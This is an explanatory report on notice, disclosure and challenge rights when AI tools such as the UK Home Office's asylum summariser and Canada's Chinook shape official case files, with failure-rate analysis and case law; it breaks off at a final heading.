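# Notice and the right to challenge when AI shapes official records

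## How AI enters an official's case file and what rights a person has

Administrative law governs how public bodies treat the people they serve and regulate. It determines who may make a decision, what they must consider, and what they owe the person affected, such as a benefit claimant, an asylum seeker or a shopkeeper applying for a licence. Its rules developed around officials who read papers, made notes and wrote letters. Many public bodies now use software between a person's evidence and the official who decides. This software, called an *AI intermediary*, may score, sort, summarise or search a case, or draft part of it, and the person affected often does not know it was used.

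In March 2025 the minister responsible for transformation at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, told Parliament that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, cautioned that "automation" can mean any technology that replaces human work, so the total includes much that most people would not call AI. Little is public about the individual tools. By September 2025 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had listed nine automated tools in welfare administration and rated six of them "low transparency".

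### One claim, from form to decision

Ruth Calder is an invented claimant with an ordinary claim. She is 54, used to work as a carer, and has had nerve pain since spinal surgery. She applies online for a means-tested benefit with an extra payment for people too ill to work. She uploads a letter from her physiotherapist and answers questions in a forty-minute telephone interview, which the agency transcribes. An official then decides whether she qualifies and for how much. Software can act on the case at four points before the decision letter reaches her.

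When Ruth submits the form, a tool for *scoring or triage* can compare it with past claims and give it a score. The DWP has used such a tool since about 2022 on requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Developers trained this tool, the Advances Model, on past fraudulent requests, and staff review any new request whose risk score passes a threshold. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, correct flags lead to about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2% of applications, and the department says that people make the final decision. A score contains no facts about Ruth's back, but it can affect how long she waits, who handles her claim and how sceptically that person reads it.

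*Data matching and calculation* come next. Software compares the income she declared with tax records, and the condition she typed with a list of diagnoses. One DWP tool, "online medical matching", picks the closest entry on a central list and is right 87% of the time, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. Big Issue reported 35% for an earlier version of what appears to be the same tool, used from 2020 to 2024, with staff correcting the rest. If the tool turns Ruth's "nerve pain after spinal surgery" into "back pain", the file holds a milder complaint than the one she reported. The calculation of her award usually follows fixed rules written by programmers. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, a survey for the Council of Europe, stressed that an authority can disclose such rules quite easily, while a system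 that learned its own patterns from data is much harder to explain.

The file may be a hundred pages long when the official opens it, and tools for *summarising and searching* can shorten the reading. A summariser condenses the interview and the medical letters. The UK Home Office uses one called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) on asylum interviews. A search tool finds the relevant guidance. The DWP's "a-cubed" does this for jobcentre staff across thousands of documents, according to Big Issue.

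The last point is *drafting reasons*. The official picks an outcome, or accepts a suggested one, and a language model writes the paragraphs that justify it. DWP's *Artificial intelligence security policy* requires staff to check the accuracy of what AI tools produce and answer for the content. That rule helps prevent false statements in the letter, but does less to prevent true statements that played no part in the official's thinking. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, explains that English courts already distrust reasons a decision-maker supplies after the event. A fluent draft written once the outcome is fixed invites the same suspicion.

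Errors can also pass between the four points. If the summariser takes "back pain" from the matched diagnosis and the drafting tool takes it from the summary, the phrase appears three times in the file, and an official could easily mistake one error for three pieces of evidence that agree.

### Retrieving text and writing it

A search tool retrieves and displays existing text, whereas a summariser built on a large language model generates new sentences. It builds them a word or part of a word at a time, according to what is probable given the transcript and the words so far. The two tools go wrong in different ways and leave different traces.

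Suppose Ruth said in her interview, "I can get to the corner shop on a good day, but then I'm in bed for two." A search for "walking" may miss this passage, or show an extract that stops at the comma. The extract is still in her words, though, and anyone who opens the transcript at that place can see what is missing. A generated summary may instead read "Claimant walks to local shops", which Ruth never said. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law for its member states, warns that chatbot answers can sound plausible and yet be false. Summaries carry the same risk, though they are more likely to contain a sentence that is nearly true.

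To prove this error, Ruth needs the summary as well as the transcript, because the transcript itself contains no mistake. The agency may not be able to recreate the summary later. Language models often produce different wording from the same input, and suppliers replace their models, so the text the official saw survives only if someone saved it. A *source link*, which connects a sentence in the AI's text to the passage it is based on, makes a false sentence quicker to check but does not help with a sentence the summariser left out. Many products combine the two operations, searching first and then writing an answer from the passages they find. These products can miss the right passage, and they can misstate the passages they do find.

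### The record and the rights attached to it

The *administrative record* is the material a public body holds on a case and uses to decide it. Ruth's includes her form, the physiotherapist's letter, the transcript, the risk score, the matched diagnosis, the summary, the official's notes, any drafts and the final reasons. Her rights arise roughly in the order of the stages of her case. The Council of Europe's handbook covers nearly all of them, but only as guidance, because the recommendations behind it have political and moral weight and do not bind states.

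*Notice* ordinarily means warning a person that a decision is coming. Where software is involved, it also means telling the person that AI is used in their case, at what stage and for what purpose. The Council of Europe wants people to know that an algorithmic system took part so that they can ask for a human to decide or to review the decision. When Wolswinkel surveyed states, only 9 of the 24 that replied had passed laws on automated decisions. France has one of the fullest rules. Under a 2016 law, an individual decision based on algorithmic processing must include a statement to that effect. On request, the authority must also explain how far the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and from where, which parameters and weights it applied to that person, and what operations it performed.

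British practice is looser. When asked in July 2025 whether claimants learn that algorithmic tools have assessed their claims, the minister pointed to the department's general Personal Information Charter (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). The department does tell customers when it may have made an automated decision about them, according to an answer of February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may not help Ruth, because her case has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person reviews the software's output and makes the final decision. Several data-protection rights apply only to a *solely automated decision*, one without meaningful human involvement.

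*Access to the file* is the right to inspect the documents on which a public body bases its decision. The Council of Europe supports broad access to official documents, but not to those still in preparation. It also accepts that an authority may withhold internal working papers to protect each office's "private sphere" of informal work.

Next is the *right to be heard*, the chance to put facts and arguments to the official before the decision. The same handbook says that, to make this useful, the authority should provide "full disclosure of the facts, arguments and evidence" on which it intends to decide. Ruth can correct "walks to local shops" only if someone shows it to her in time. The handbook does not settle which of the two passages covers an AI summary.

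*Reasons* tell the person why a decision was made. The Council of Europe expects them in every administrative decision. English common law imposes no general duty to give them, as Sales noted, but statutes and fairness often require them, and British claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal. *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, a comparative chapter by Conticelli, gives the example of a restaurant owner who applies online for a pandemic grant and sees a page saying that she does not qualify. The page gives no reason and no chance to amend the form, so she cannot find out whether she failed a condition or made a typing error.

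A person who disagrees with the outcome can usually begin with an internal review by the same public body. If legislation provides an *appeal*, a tribunal may then be able to look at the evidence and decide the case afresh. In *judicial review*, a court checks whether the decision was lawful, meaning that the official had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and reached a conclusion that a reasonable official could reach. (The Council of Europe uses the term more widely, to include scrutiny of the merits.) With an appeal, Ruth can take her transcript and her physiotherapist's letter to a tribunal and win without learning what the summary said. A person who has only judicial review must show that the error made the decision unlawful, and their case may depend entirely on a summary they have not seen.

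Judicial review is also a poor way to obtain documents. English courts hearing such claims do not ordinarily order disclosure or hear witnesses. They rely on the *duty of candour*, which obliges the public body to explain fully the facts relevant to the issues before the court. Sales expects this approach to be difficult to apply to software, because claimants may need the code, experts to interpret it and cross-examination of those experts, all within the short time that judicial review allows. The duty also helps only people who have already brought a claim, and someone who does not know that a summary exists has little reason to bring a claim about it.

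### Equality of arms and the duty to disclose

Two doctrines dominate the argument over whether a person must see the AI's output, and they began in different places.

*Equality of arms* comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when someone's civil rights and obligations are at stake. The European Court of Human Rights defines it as a reasonable opportunity for each party to present its case without being at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. The principle began as a rule for courts. It presupposes two sides and a judge, and it applies to a public authority as a litigant. It starts to matter for Ruth when her dispute reaches a tribunal.

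It can nevertheless cover what the authority did earlier. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) gives as one example *Hentrich v France* (1994), where an authority's reasons were too brief and general for the applicant to make a reasoned challenge, and the courts would not let her submit her own arguments. But nobody has an absolute right to the disclosure of evidence, and the Court treats immigration disputes as outside Article 6, though it has applied the article to a British dispute over housing benefit. Wolswinkel recorded the concern that few citizens could investigate an automated system without expert help, even if they had all the information about it.

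The *duty to disclose* comes from the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it. It is part of procedural fairness, which English judges long called natural justice. The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, sets out the two classic requirements: an unbiased decision-maker, and prior notice with an effective opportunity to respond. The person needs disclosure to respond effectively. In *Kanda v Government of Malaya* (1962), Lord Denning held that a right to be heard is worth something only if the person knows the case against them. Kanda was a dismissed police inspector, and the officer who judged the charge against him had a damning report from a board of inquiry that Kanda never saw.

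The common-law duty therefore began as a rule for decision-makers. It applies while the official is still deciding, even if there is no opposing party and nobody later goes to court. Admin Law BC's *Duty to be Fair*, a Canadian guide, explains that the more a decision matters to the person, the closer the procedure must come to that of a court. An authority with good grounds to withhold the full material may still have to supply the *gist*, the substance of the case that the person must answer.

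### Evidence or private working?

Suppose the official skims the transcript, relies on the summary's sentence "Claimant walks to local shops" and refuses Ruth the extra payment. The main question in this field is whether the AI's output is something the person must see or part of the official's private working. The summary resembles an official's own notes, which no one expects to see, and Ruth already knows what she said in the interview. But like the report in *Kanda*, it is an account that the decision-maker did not write, that may have counted against her and that she had no chance to answer. The answer may differ from tool to tool, because a search result shows words already in the evidence, while a generated summary can add a claim that was not there.

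Courts, governments and scholars have moved towards five views.

- An authority need not disclose an aid as long as an official considers the evidence and takes the decision.
- Common-law fairness already obliges the decision-maker to show a person any AI output that may count against them.
- European equality of arms requires disclosure, because an authority that alone can see the output has an unfair advantage when the decision comes before a court.
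- General principles are too uncertain to do this work, so legislatures must write duties of notice and explanation into statute.
- Challenges by individuals will miss most errors however much people learn about their own cases, so audits and outside oversight have to look for faults across the whole system.

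## The UK's AI summaries of asylum interviews

The British asylum system is the best-documented case for testing these five views. People who claim asylum in the UK are interviewed by a Home Office official about what they fear and why. The transcript is often the main evidence in the claim, and it can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, a language model has summarised these transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office published an evaluation of its trials, and MPs and campaigners have since obtained more information through parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests, although some of the answers contradict one another.

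### Two tools and one model

ACS works on one person's transcript at a time. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), is a chat-style assistant that answers questions about countries, such as whether the police in a particular country protect women from violent relatives. It finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country policy notes, along with the department's replies to earlier research requests. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials cannot decide a claim with either tool alone, and those who use APS must still open the full country note.

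APS and ACS both write new text, but their errors affect applicants differently. The Home Office publishes its country notes, so a lawyer can check a refusal letter's statements about a country against them. An ACS error concerns what the applicant said in an interview, and it may influence the official's view of the claim without appearing in the letter.

The Home Office's public documents mention only "a Large Language Model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group released in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies it as GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the Home Office uses through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This is consistent with earlier documents obtained by the campaign group Foxglove, which refer to a GPT-4-based model, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

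APS reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. Norris (2026), then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. In a second answer, dated the same day as the first, Norris wrote that ACS was not yet operational.

The government's independent borders inspector inspected asylum casework between these two rollouts. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the reliability of APS "varied". Of 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey in summer 2025, 95 had used APS and six had used ACS, which had so far run only as a pilot. Excluding those who marked the question as not applicable, 72 of 138 agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and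 ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers told inspectors they had dealt with these instances. Such unapproved use is a problem for any duty of notice, because an authority cannot tell a person about software it does not know its staff have used.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two of its decision-making units, in two eight-week phases. From May to June 2024, 60 officials worked with the summaries and 15 worked without them. From September to October, 45 worked with them and 15 without. Participants logged their own work on 334 cases with ACS and 95 without.

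In the pilot, officials with a summary spent an average of 23 fewer minutes reading the transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Ministers maintain that officials still read all the evidence, but the time saved in the pilot was time spent reading the transcript. Some officials said they had saved very little time because the summaries had no source links, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot technically simple.

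Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases continued in the ordinary way. The officials in the pilot saw only summaries that had passed this check, so their experience is a guide to ACS only with that check in place. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence, that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up feedback arrangements like those for APS. None of these measures would stop a bad summary from reaching an official.

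The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but few people answered the survey. In the first phase, 26 of the 60 officials responded. In the second, only six of 45 did, and the department left their answers out. All of the survey percentages for ACS correspond to whole numbers out of 26, so the 23% would be six people. On the same arithmetic, 17 wanted to keep using the tool, 20 thought it helped them understand a case quickly, and 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information. With so few responses, the survey is weak evidence of how common doubts would be among all caseworkers.

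Reviewers sampled cases from both groups and found that similar proportions met the department's standard for decision quality. They attributed none of the failures to ACS. But the evaluation does not give the sample size, and the department's quality scores are fairly imprecise. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. A modest effect on decisions could easily go unnoticed. All 11 officials interviewed after the second phase denied that the summary had influenced their decisions, but it may have done so without their noticing.

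The APS pilot ran from October to December 2024 in two other units, with 50 officials using the tool and 30 in the comparison group. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 25 of them while writing the decision. They reported that 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79% were confident that APS represented the country notes accurately, and just over half wanted to keep using it.

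The Home Office acknowledged the limits of its evaluation. It had picked the units because they were available, it relied on participants' own reports, and the numbers were too small to test whether effects differed across groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

### The checks since the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries produced in live use. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), based partly on the department's freedom-of-information replies, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed, or that the first reviewer flagged, went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again.

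The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries without a published result. A reviewer may have flagged some of these without failing them, since the second review covered 11 more summaries than had failed the first. But the Home Office may equally have counted flagged summaries as passes. The 19 results are best treated as unknown, so the failure rate depends on what one assumes about them.

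The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. The last column gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way from many random samples would contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

| Assumption | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 all passed | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| The 19 do not count | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19% to 31% |
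| The 19 all failed | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26% to 38% |
| Only failures at the second review count | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

The second review deserves some weight. If all 45 original failures were among the 56, the second reviewers cleared at least 15 of them, so specialists often disagree about whether a summary is good enough. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners called both the 22% and the 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. All the intervals in the table lie above 9%. But the comparison is only rough, because the pilot's reviewers applied a different test and the department has not published how many summaries the 9% is based on.

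These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random, but it has not published how it picked them. If specialists chose summaries that looked suspicious, the true rate would be lower than 22%. Few of the summaries can have come from officials' complaints, because the feedback inbox received only seven reports in four months. If the specialists favoured short or simple interviews, the true rate would be higher. The sample also covers only the first months of a tool that the department says is still in "early deployment and iteration", so later changes to the instructions or the model could make these figures out of date. And 203 summaries are too few to show whether failures are more common for, say, one nationality or people who spoke through an interpreter.

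Open Rights Group emphasised how few summaries specialists checked, putting the share at 0.3%. It divided the 203 checked summaries by about 70,000, which is four months of cases at the Home Office's average of 17,515 a month. The department has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, and 70,000 may well be too high. Tuckett reported that the queue of people waiting for a first decision fell below 50,000 in November 2025. Seventy thousand separate interviews in four months would exceed that whole queue, so the monthly figure may count some cases more than once. The share checked hardly affects the estimate of a failure rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. It matters because almost all summaries in live use go to officials without a specialist's check, whereas in the pilot a specialist looked at every summary before use.

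APS is in a worse position. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialist testing of APS was continuing. By August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system as a whole. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Many other things could explain these changes, including a smaller queue and high staff turnover, so the figures do not show that ACS slowed decisions. But nobody has yet shown that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot led to faster decisions for applicants.

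### Why leaving out a key fact cannot fail a summary

The 22% figure depends on what counts as a failure. Specialists score each summary on a form with five criteria. In September 2026 the Home Office explained, in a reply that Illingworth quotes, that a summary fails if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency. Consistency means agreement with the facts in the transcript.

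Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

Suppose an applicant says that police held him for a day in 2019 after a protest, and then for three weeks in 2022, when they beat him. The summary reads "Detained for one day in 2019 following a protest." This is accurate, so the summary does well on consistency. It should score badly on relevance, because it omits the event on which the claim mostly depends, but the relevance score has no effect on the result. Only the judgement about usefulness can still fail the summary. Some strict specialists may fail it on that ground, but others could reasonably think that it still gives an official a general idea of the claim.

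The pilot's reviewers removed summaries with missing information as well as inaccurate ones. Marking since the rollout has been more lenient on omissions, yet the failure rate is higher. Either inaccurate or unhelpful summaries have become more common, or the specialists now mark more severely, or the sample leans towards problem cases. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The 22% does not include every summary with a serious omission, so if the sample is at all representative, the true share of summaries that an applicant would want to correct is probably higher.

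The Home Office's monthly quality check, which ministers have pointed to as a safeguard, does not fill this gap. It covers the official's interview and decision, including whether the official considered all the documents, but Illingworth notes that it does not cover the summary.

### What applicants learn

Applicants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary that ACS makes from it. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office does not release "process and/or tooling details" to asylum claimants, and that AI had not changed this. In an August 2026 letter, Turley confirmed that the department does not specifically tell asylum seekers about the use of AI in their claims. The Home Office did not tell interviewees about ACS during the pilot either, according to a freedom-of-information reply.

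Norris's answer treats ACS like any other office software, on the view that an authority need not disclose an aid so long as an official makes the decision. Three barristers reached a different conclusion in March 2026, in an opinion the campaigners commissioned. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion as opening the way to challenges by applicants who believe the department used AI on their claims. The opinion can help only applicants who suspect that AI was used.

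### What the Home Office withholds, and its reasons

Much of what outsiders know came from eleven written parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and ten freedom-of-information requests. The Home Office refused five of the ten requests, saying they would cost too much to answer. It has withheld several kinds of material, for different reasons.

The prompt specifying what the model should include in a summary and what it should leave out is not public. Open Rights Group reported in January 2026 that the department had refused a request for it. Illingworth tried to reconstruct the prompt and ran the reconstruction a hundred times to see how the summaries varied.

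The Home Office refused a request for information on how it had evaluated the pilots, and the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its decision of 8 June, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO accepted that the Home Office could rely on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, for the formulation of government policy and for information provided in confidence. The decision came six weeks after ACS went live, although the request predated the launch. The policy exemption looks like a weaker ground for withholding test results from a tool already in daily use, and the department has released some results of its later checks.

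*Impact assessments.* A data protection impact assessment sets out a project's privacy risks, and an equality impact assessment sets out its effects on groups that discrimination law protects. In April, Tapp (2026), a junior Home Office minister, answered in *Asylum* that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments. It was updating the equality assessments after the pilots and intended to publish them "in due course", once ACS was fully operational. Open Rights Group has since obtained redacted versions of the data protection assessments. The equality assessments were still unpublished in late October, according to Illingworth. The Home Office stated in its 2025 evaluation that the equality assessments demonstrated compliance with its equality duty, but outsiders cannot check this.

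British government departments are supposed to describe their algorithmic tools on a public register, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Neither ACS nor APS is on it. The Home Office's only entry concerns visitor visas, while the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered tools that summarise. The Home Office says that development began before the standard became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. That would explain a delay in registering the pilot, but it is less persuasive for a tool that went to every asylum caseworker in April 2026, by which time the department intended to use it on thousands of claims.

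According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office has also acknowledged that it did not follow the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments issued in February 2025. It plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. In October 2026 the campaigners asked it to suspend both tools and commission one. Later that month Open Rights Group's *New report* added that officials across the immigration system routinely cite national security when they refuse requests about AI or redact their replies.

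## The view that an aid need not be disclosed if an official decides

The Home Office told Parliament that it does not give asylum claimants details of its tools, and that AI had not changed this. It was relying on the old and fairly respectable idea that courts in judicial review examine the decision and the reasons for it, and that how the official worked through the paperwork is a matter for the authority.

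Defenders of the view can point out that Ruth Calder already has her transcript, her physiotherapist's letter and the refusal, and that she can appeal. If the official refused the extra payment because she "walks to local shops", the refusal letter ought to give that reason, and she can answer it from the transcript. If the letter gives no proper reason, she can complain about that instead. Either way, the argument is about her health. She would have the same remedies if a junior colleague had misread the interview and left a wrong note on the file. Officials have always used colleagues' notes, checklists and stock paragraphs without disclosing them, so a special rule for software needs a justification beyond the software being new.

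Disclosure also takes time and money, and it can move the dispute away from the claim. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who wanted to study management in Canada, challenged the refusal of her study permit. Her lawyers filed an affidavit of 1,105 pages, nearly all of it exhibits, about the software the visa office had used. In *Mehrara v Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) allowed her claim on much simpler grounds, because the officer doubted that the course was a logical step in her career without dealing with the detailed study plan in which she explained why it was. The judge could decide this from her evidence and the officer's few sentences of reasons.

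### Advice inside a department, and questions about an official's mind

The main English authority is *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981). At a public inquiry into two motorway schemes near Birmingham, objectors wanted to cross-examine civil servants about the department's method of forecasting traffic, but the inspector refused. After the inquiry closed, the department revised its method, and the new version predicted slower traffic growth. The minister approved the roads without reopening the inquiry. A majority of the House of Lords found nothing unfair in this. Lord Diplock reasoned that no minister can personally know everything a decision requires, so the law treats the knowledge and expertise of the department's civil servants as the minister's own. The minister therefore did not have to show objectors the advice those civil servants gave. Lord Edmund-Davies dissented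 because he thought the refusal of cross-examination was unfair.

If software is simply part of the department, its output looks like advice of this kind, but *Bushell* gives more support to withholding an official's queries to a policy search tool than to withholding a summary of a claimant's evidence. The advice in *Bushell* concerned a forecasting method that the government applied to roads across the country, and the objectors knew at the inquiry which method it had used. A summary of Ruth's interview is an account of what she said and contains no departmental expertise. She is better placed than anyone to correct it.

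*United States v Morgan* (1941) protects the official more directly. The US Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents persuaded a trial court to let them question him under oath about how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whom litigants may not cross-examine about how he reached a judgment. In *Overton Park* (1971) the Court allowed such questions after a strong showing of bad faith, or where officials made no formal findings and questioning them is the only way to learn why they acted.

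*Morgan* concerns how an official reasoned, and it gives weaker support for withholding the material the official considered. In 1938, in an earlier round of the same dispute, the Supreme Court set aside the Secretary's order because he adopted findings drafted by the department's own prosecuting lawyers, which the agents had no chance to contest. American courts also expect agencies to defend their methods. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, point out that an agency that bases a regulation on a mathematical model must explain the model's assumptions and know its limits. They argue that an agency using a language model should do the same, and should also explain how it prompted the model and checked its output. Their argument concerns general regulations, for which the law already requires a full public explanation, so it does not automatically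 apply to a single benefit claim.

### How Chinook works

Canadian judges have dealt with undisclosed aids more often than most because of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, developed it in 2018 to cope with a growing number of applications to visit, study or work temporarily. The department's main database, the Global Case Management System, spreads each application over several screens, which load slowly in offices with poor connections. Chinook copies the information into Microsoft Excel.

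In Chinook's Module 3, an officer sees applications laid out in columns, such as age and marital status, and can open the applicant's documents at the same time. Module 4, used for the decision, offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt to the applicant. The officer must record the decision in the main database, and the reasons there, which lawyers call the GCMS notes, are legally part of the decision.

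Another module handles "indicators". Officers submit keywords for features that worry the department, or for applicants who need a quick answer, such as people travelling to a wedding. If an application matches, a flag appears and the database records it; otherwise the entry reads "N/A". IRCC will not publish the keywords because it says this could help people commit fraud.

IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, it reported efficiency gains of 18% to 30% in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020, and said that officers review applications as thoroughly as before. *Is This Not Enough?*, by Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), reports complaints from immigration lawyers that officers sometimes rely on the condensed view and send generic refusals. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian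 immigration firm, argued that whether Chinook counts as AI does not matter, since the tool shapes how officers review a file in any case.

Officers can also type *working notes* into the spreadsheet. The user manual compares these to a "post-it note" marking something that needs attention. IRCC designed Chinook to store no client information, which it describes as a protection for privacy, and each day the department deletes everything the tool generates. Most of the spreadsheet's contents remain in the main database, but the working notes do not, so they are gone by the time an applicant receives a refusal and finds a lawyer.

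### The Canadian visa cases

The leading case is *Haghshenas v Canada*, decided by the Federal Court (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted to install lifts and escalators, applied for a work permit. An officer in Ankara refused it, partly because his business plan projected more than $540,000 in first-year profit without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on AI, in the form of Chinook, and could not be reasonable until someone explained how the software affected outcomes. The court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found its use irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. Justice Brown wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

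The case has limited reach for two reasons. First, the judge put the duty of fairness at the low end because foreign nationals have no unqualified right to enter Canada, and earlier rulings he relied on added that a refused worker can usually apply again. An asylum seeker or a disabled claimant has much more at stake. Second, although this is the best-known Canadian ruling on AI in government decisions, the department says the software involved, Chinook, contains no AI. In its briefing to the committee, IRCC complained that judges kept linking Chinook with AI, and then cited *Haghshenas* in its own support.

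Later judges took the same approach. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) recounts that the applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost on this point because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman whose relatives received near-identical refusals argued that the officer had let the software decide. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more troubling. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court asked for "clear evidence" that the use of Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. According to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, meeting that standard would probably be expensive, since an applicant might have to hire a technical expert.

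Applicants have nevertheless won several of these cases, always because of flaws in the officers' reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not engaged with the applicant's study plan. Justice Grammond did not find that Chinook caused this, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

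*Ilyas v Canada* is perhaps the best example for defenders of the view. A Pakistani businessman noticed that three entries on his file bore the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and inferred that no human had taken part. The Federal Court (2025) rejected the inference for lack of evidence, and he learned nothing about the software. The court still set the refusal aside, because the officer had called his business purpose "insufficiently substantiated" without saying why. The government's lawyers offered a plausible explanation at the hearing, but the judge declined to consider it because the officer had not given it.

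Rulings from 2026 fit this pattern, though the published accounts do not mention Chinook. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that the court in *Kamyab* reaffirmed the low standard of fairness for visas and work permits. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* describes a refusal that the court sent back because government counsel could not supply reasons the visa officer had left out.

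Canada has also made reasons easier to get. Haghshenas had complained that his refusal came without the officer's notes, and the court told him that applicants must ask for them. The department has attached officers' notes to most temporary-residence refusals since July 2025 and to most permanent-residence refusals since May 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. If the person needs reasons, this reform is more useful than a list of tools.

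### What *Mehrara* decided about the deleted notes

Mehrara's lawyers wanted the working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. They thought it pointless to request what the department had already deleted, so they had not used the ordinary procedure for obtaining documents from a visa office. Justice Battista considered the request anyway and refused each item for a different reason.

He treated the working notes as evidence of passing thoughts, which the final reasons replaced. A court reviews the reasons an officer gave, not those the officer considered and dropped, and he thought judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to review every interim thought. The indicators did not matter because the file was marked "N/A" and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. Apart from the notes, the spreadsheet only rearranged information already on record. He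 also kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, but added that an applicant can rebut it without much difficulty when the reasons omit something important.

Justice Battista warned in the ruling that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, argues that the case follows from *deliberative secrecy*, the rule that courts do not look into a decision-maker's internal deliberations without some sign of unlawfulness. It concludes that people who want to learn about government software should rely on access-to-information requests and changes to legislation instead of court cases.

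An applicant must show that the tool affected the decision, but the department deletes the material that might show it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls transparency the unresolved problem in these cases for much the same reason. Mehrara's lawyers did obtain the manual and cross-examine the officer, but few visa applicants can afford to do either.

### Reasons for the case, not the source code

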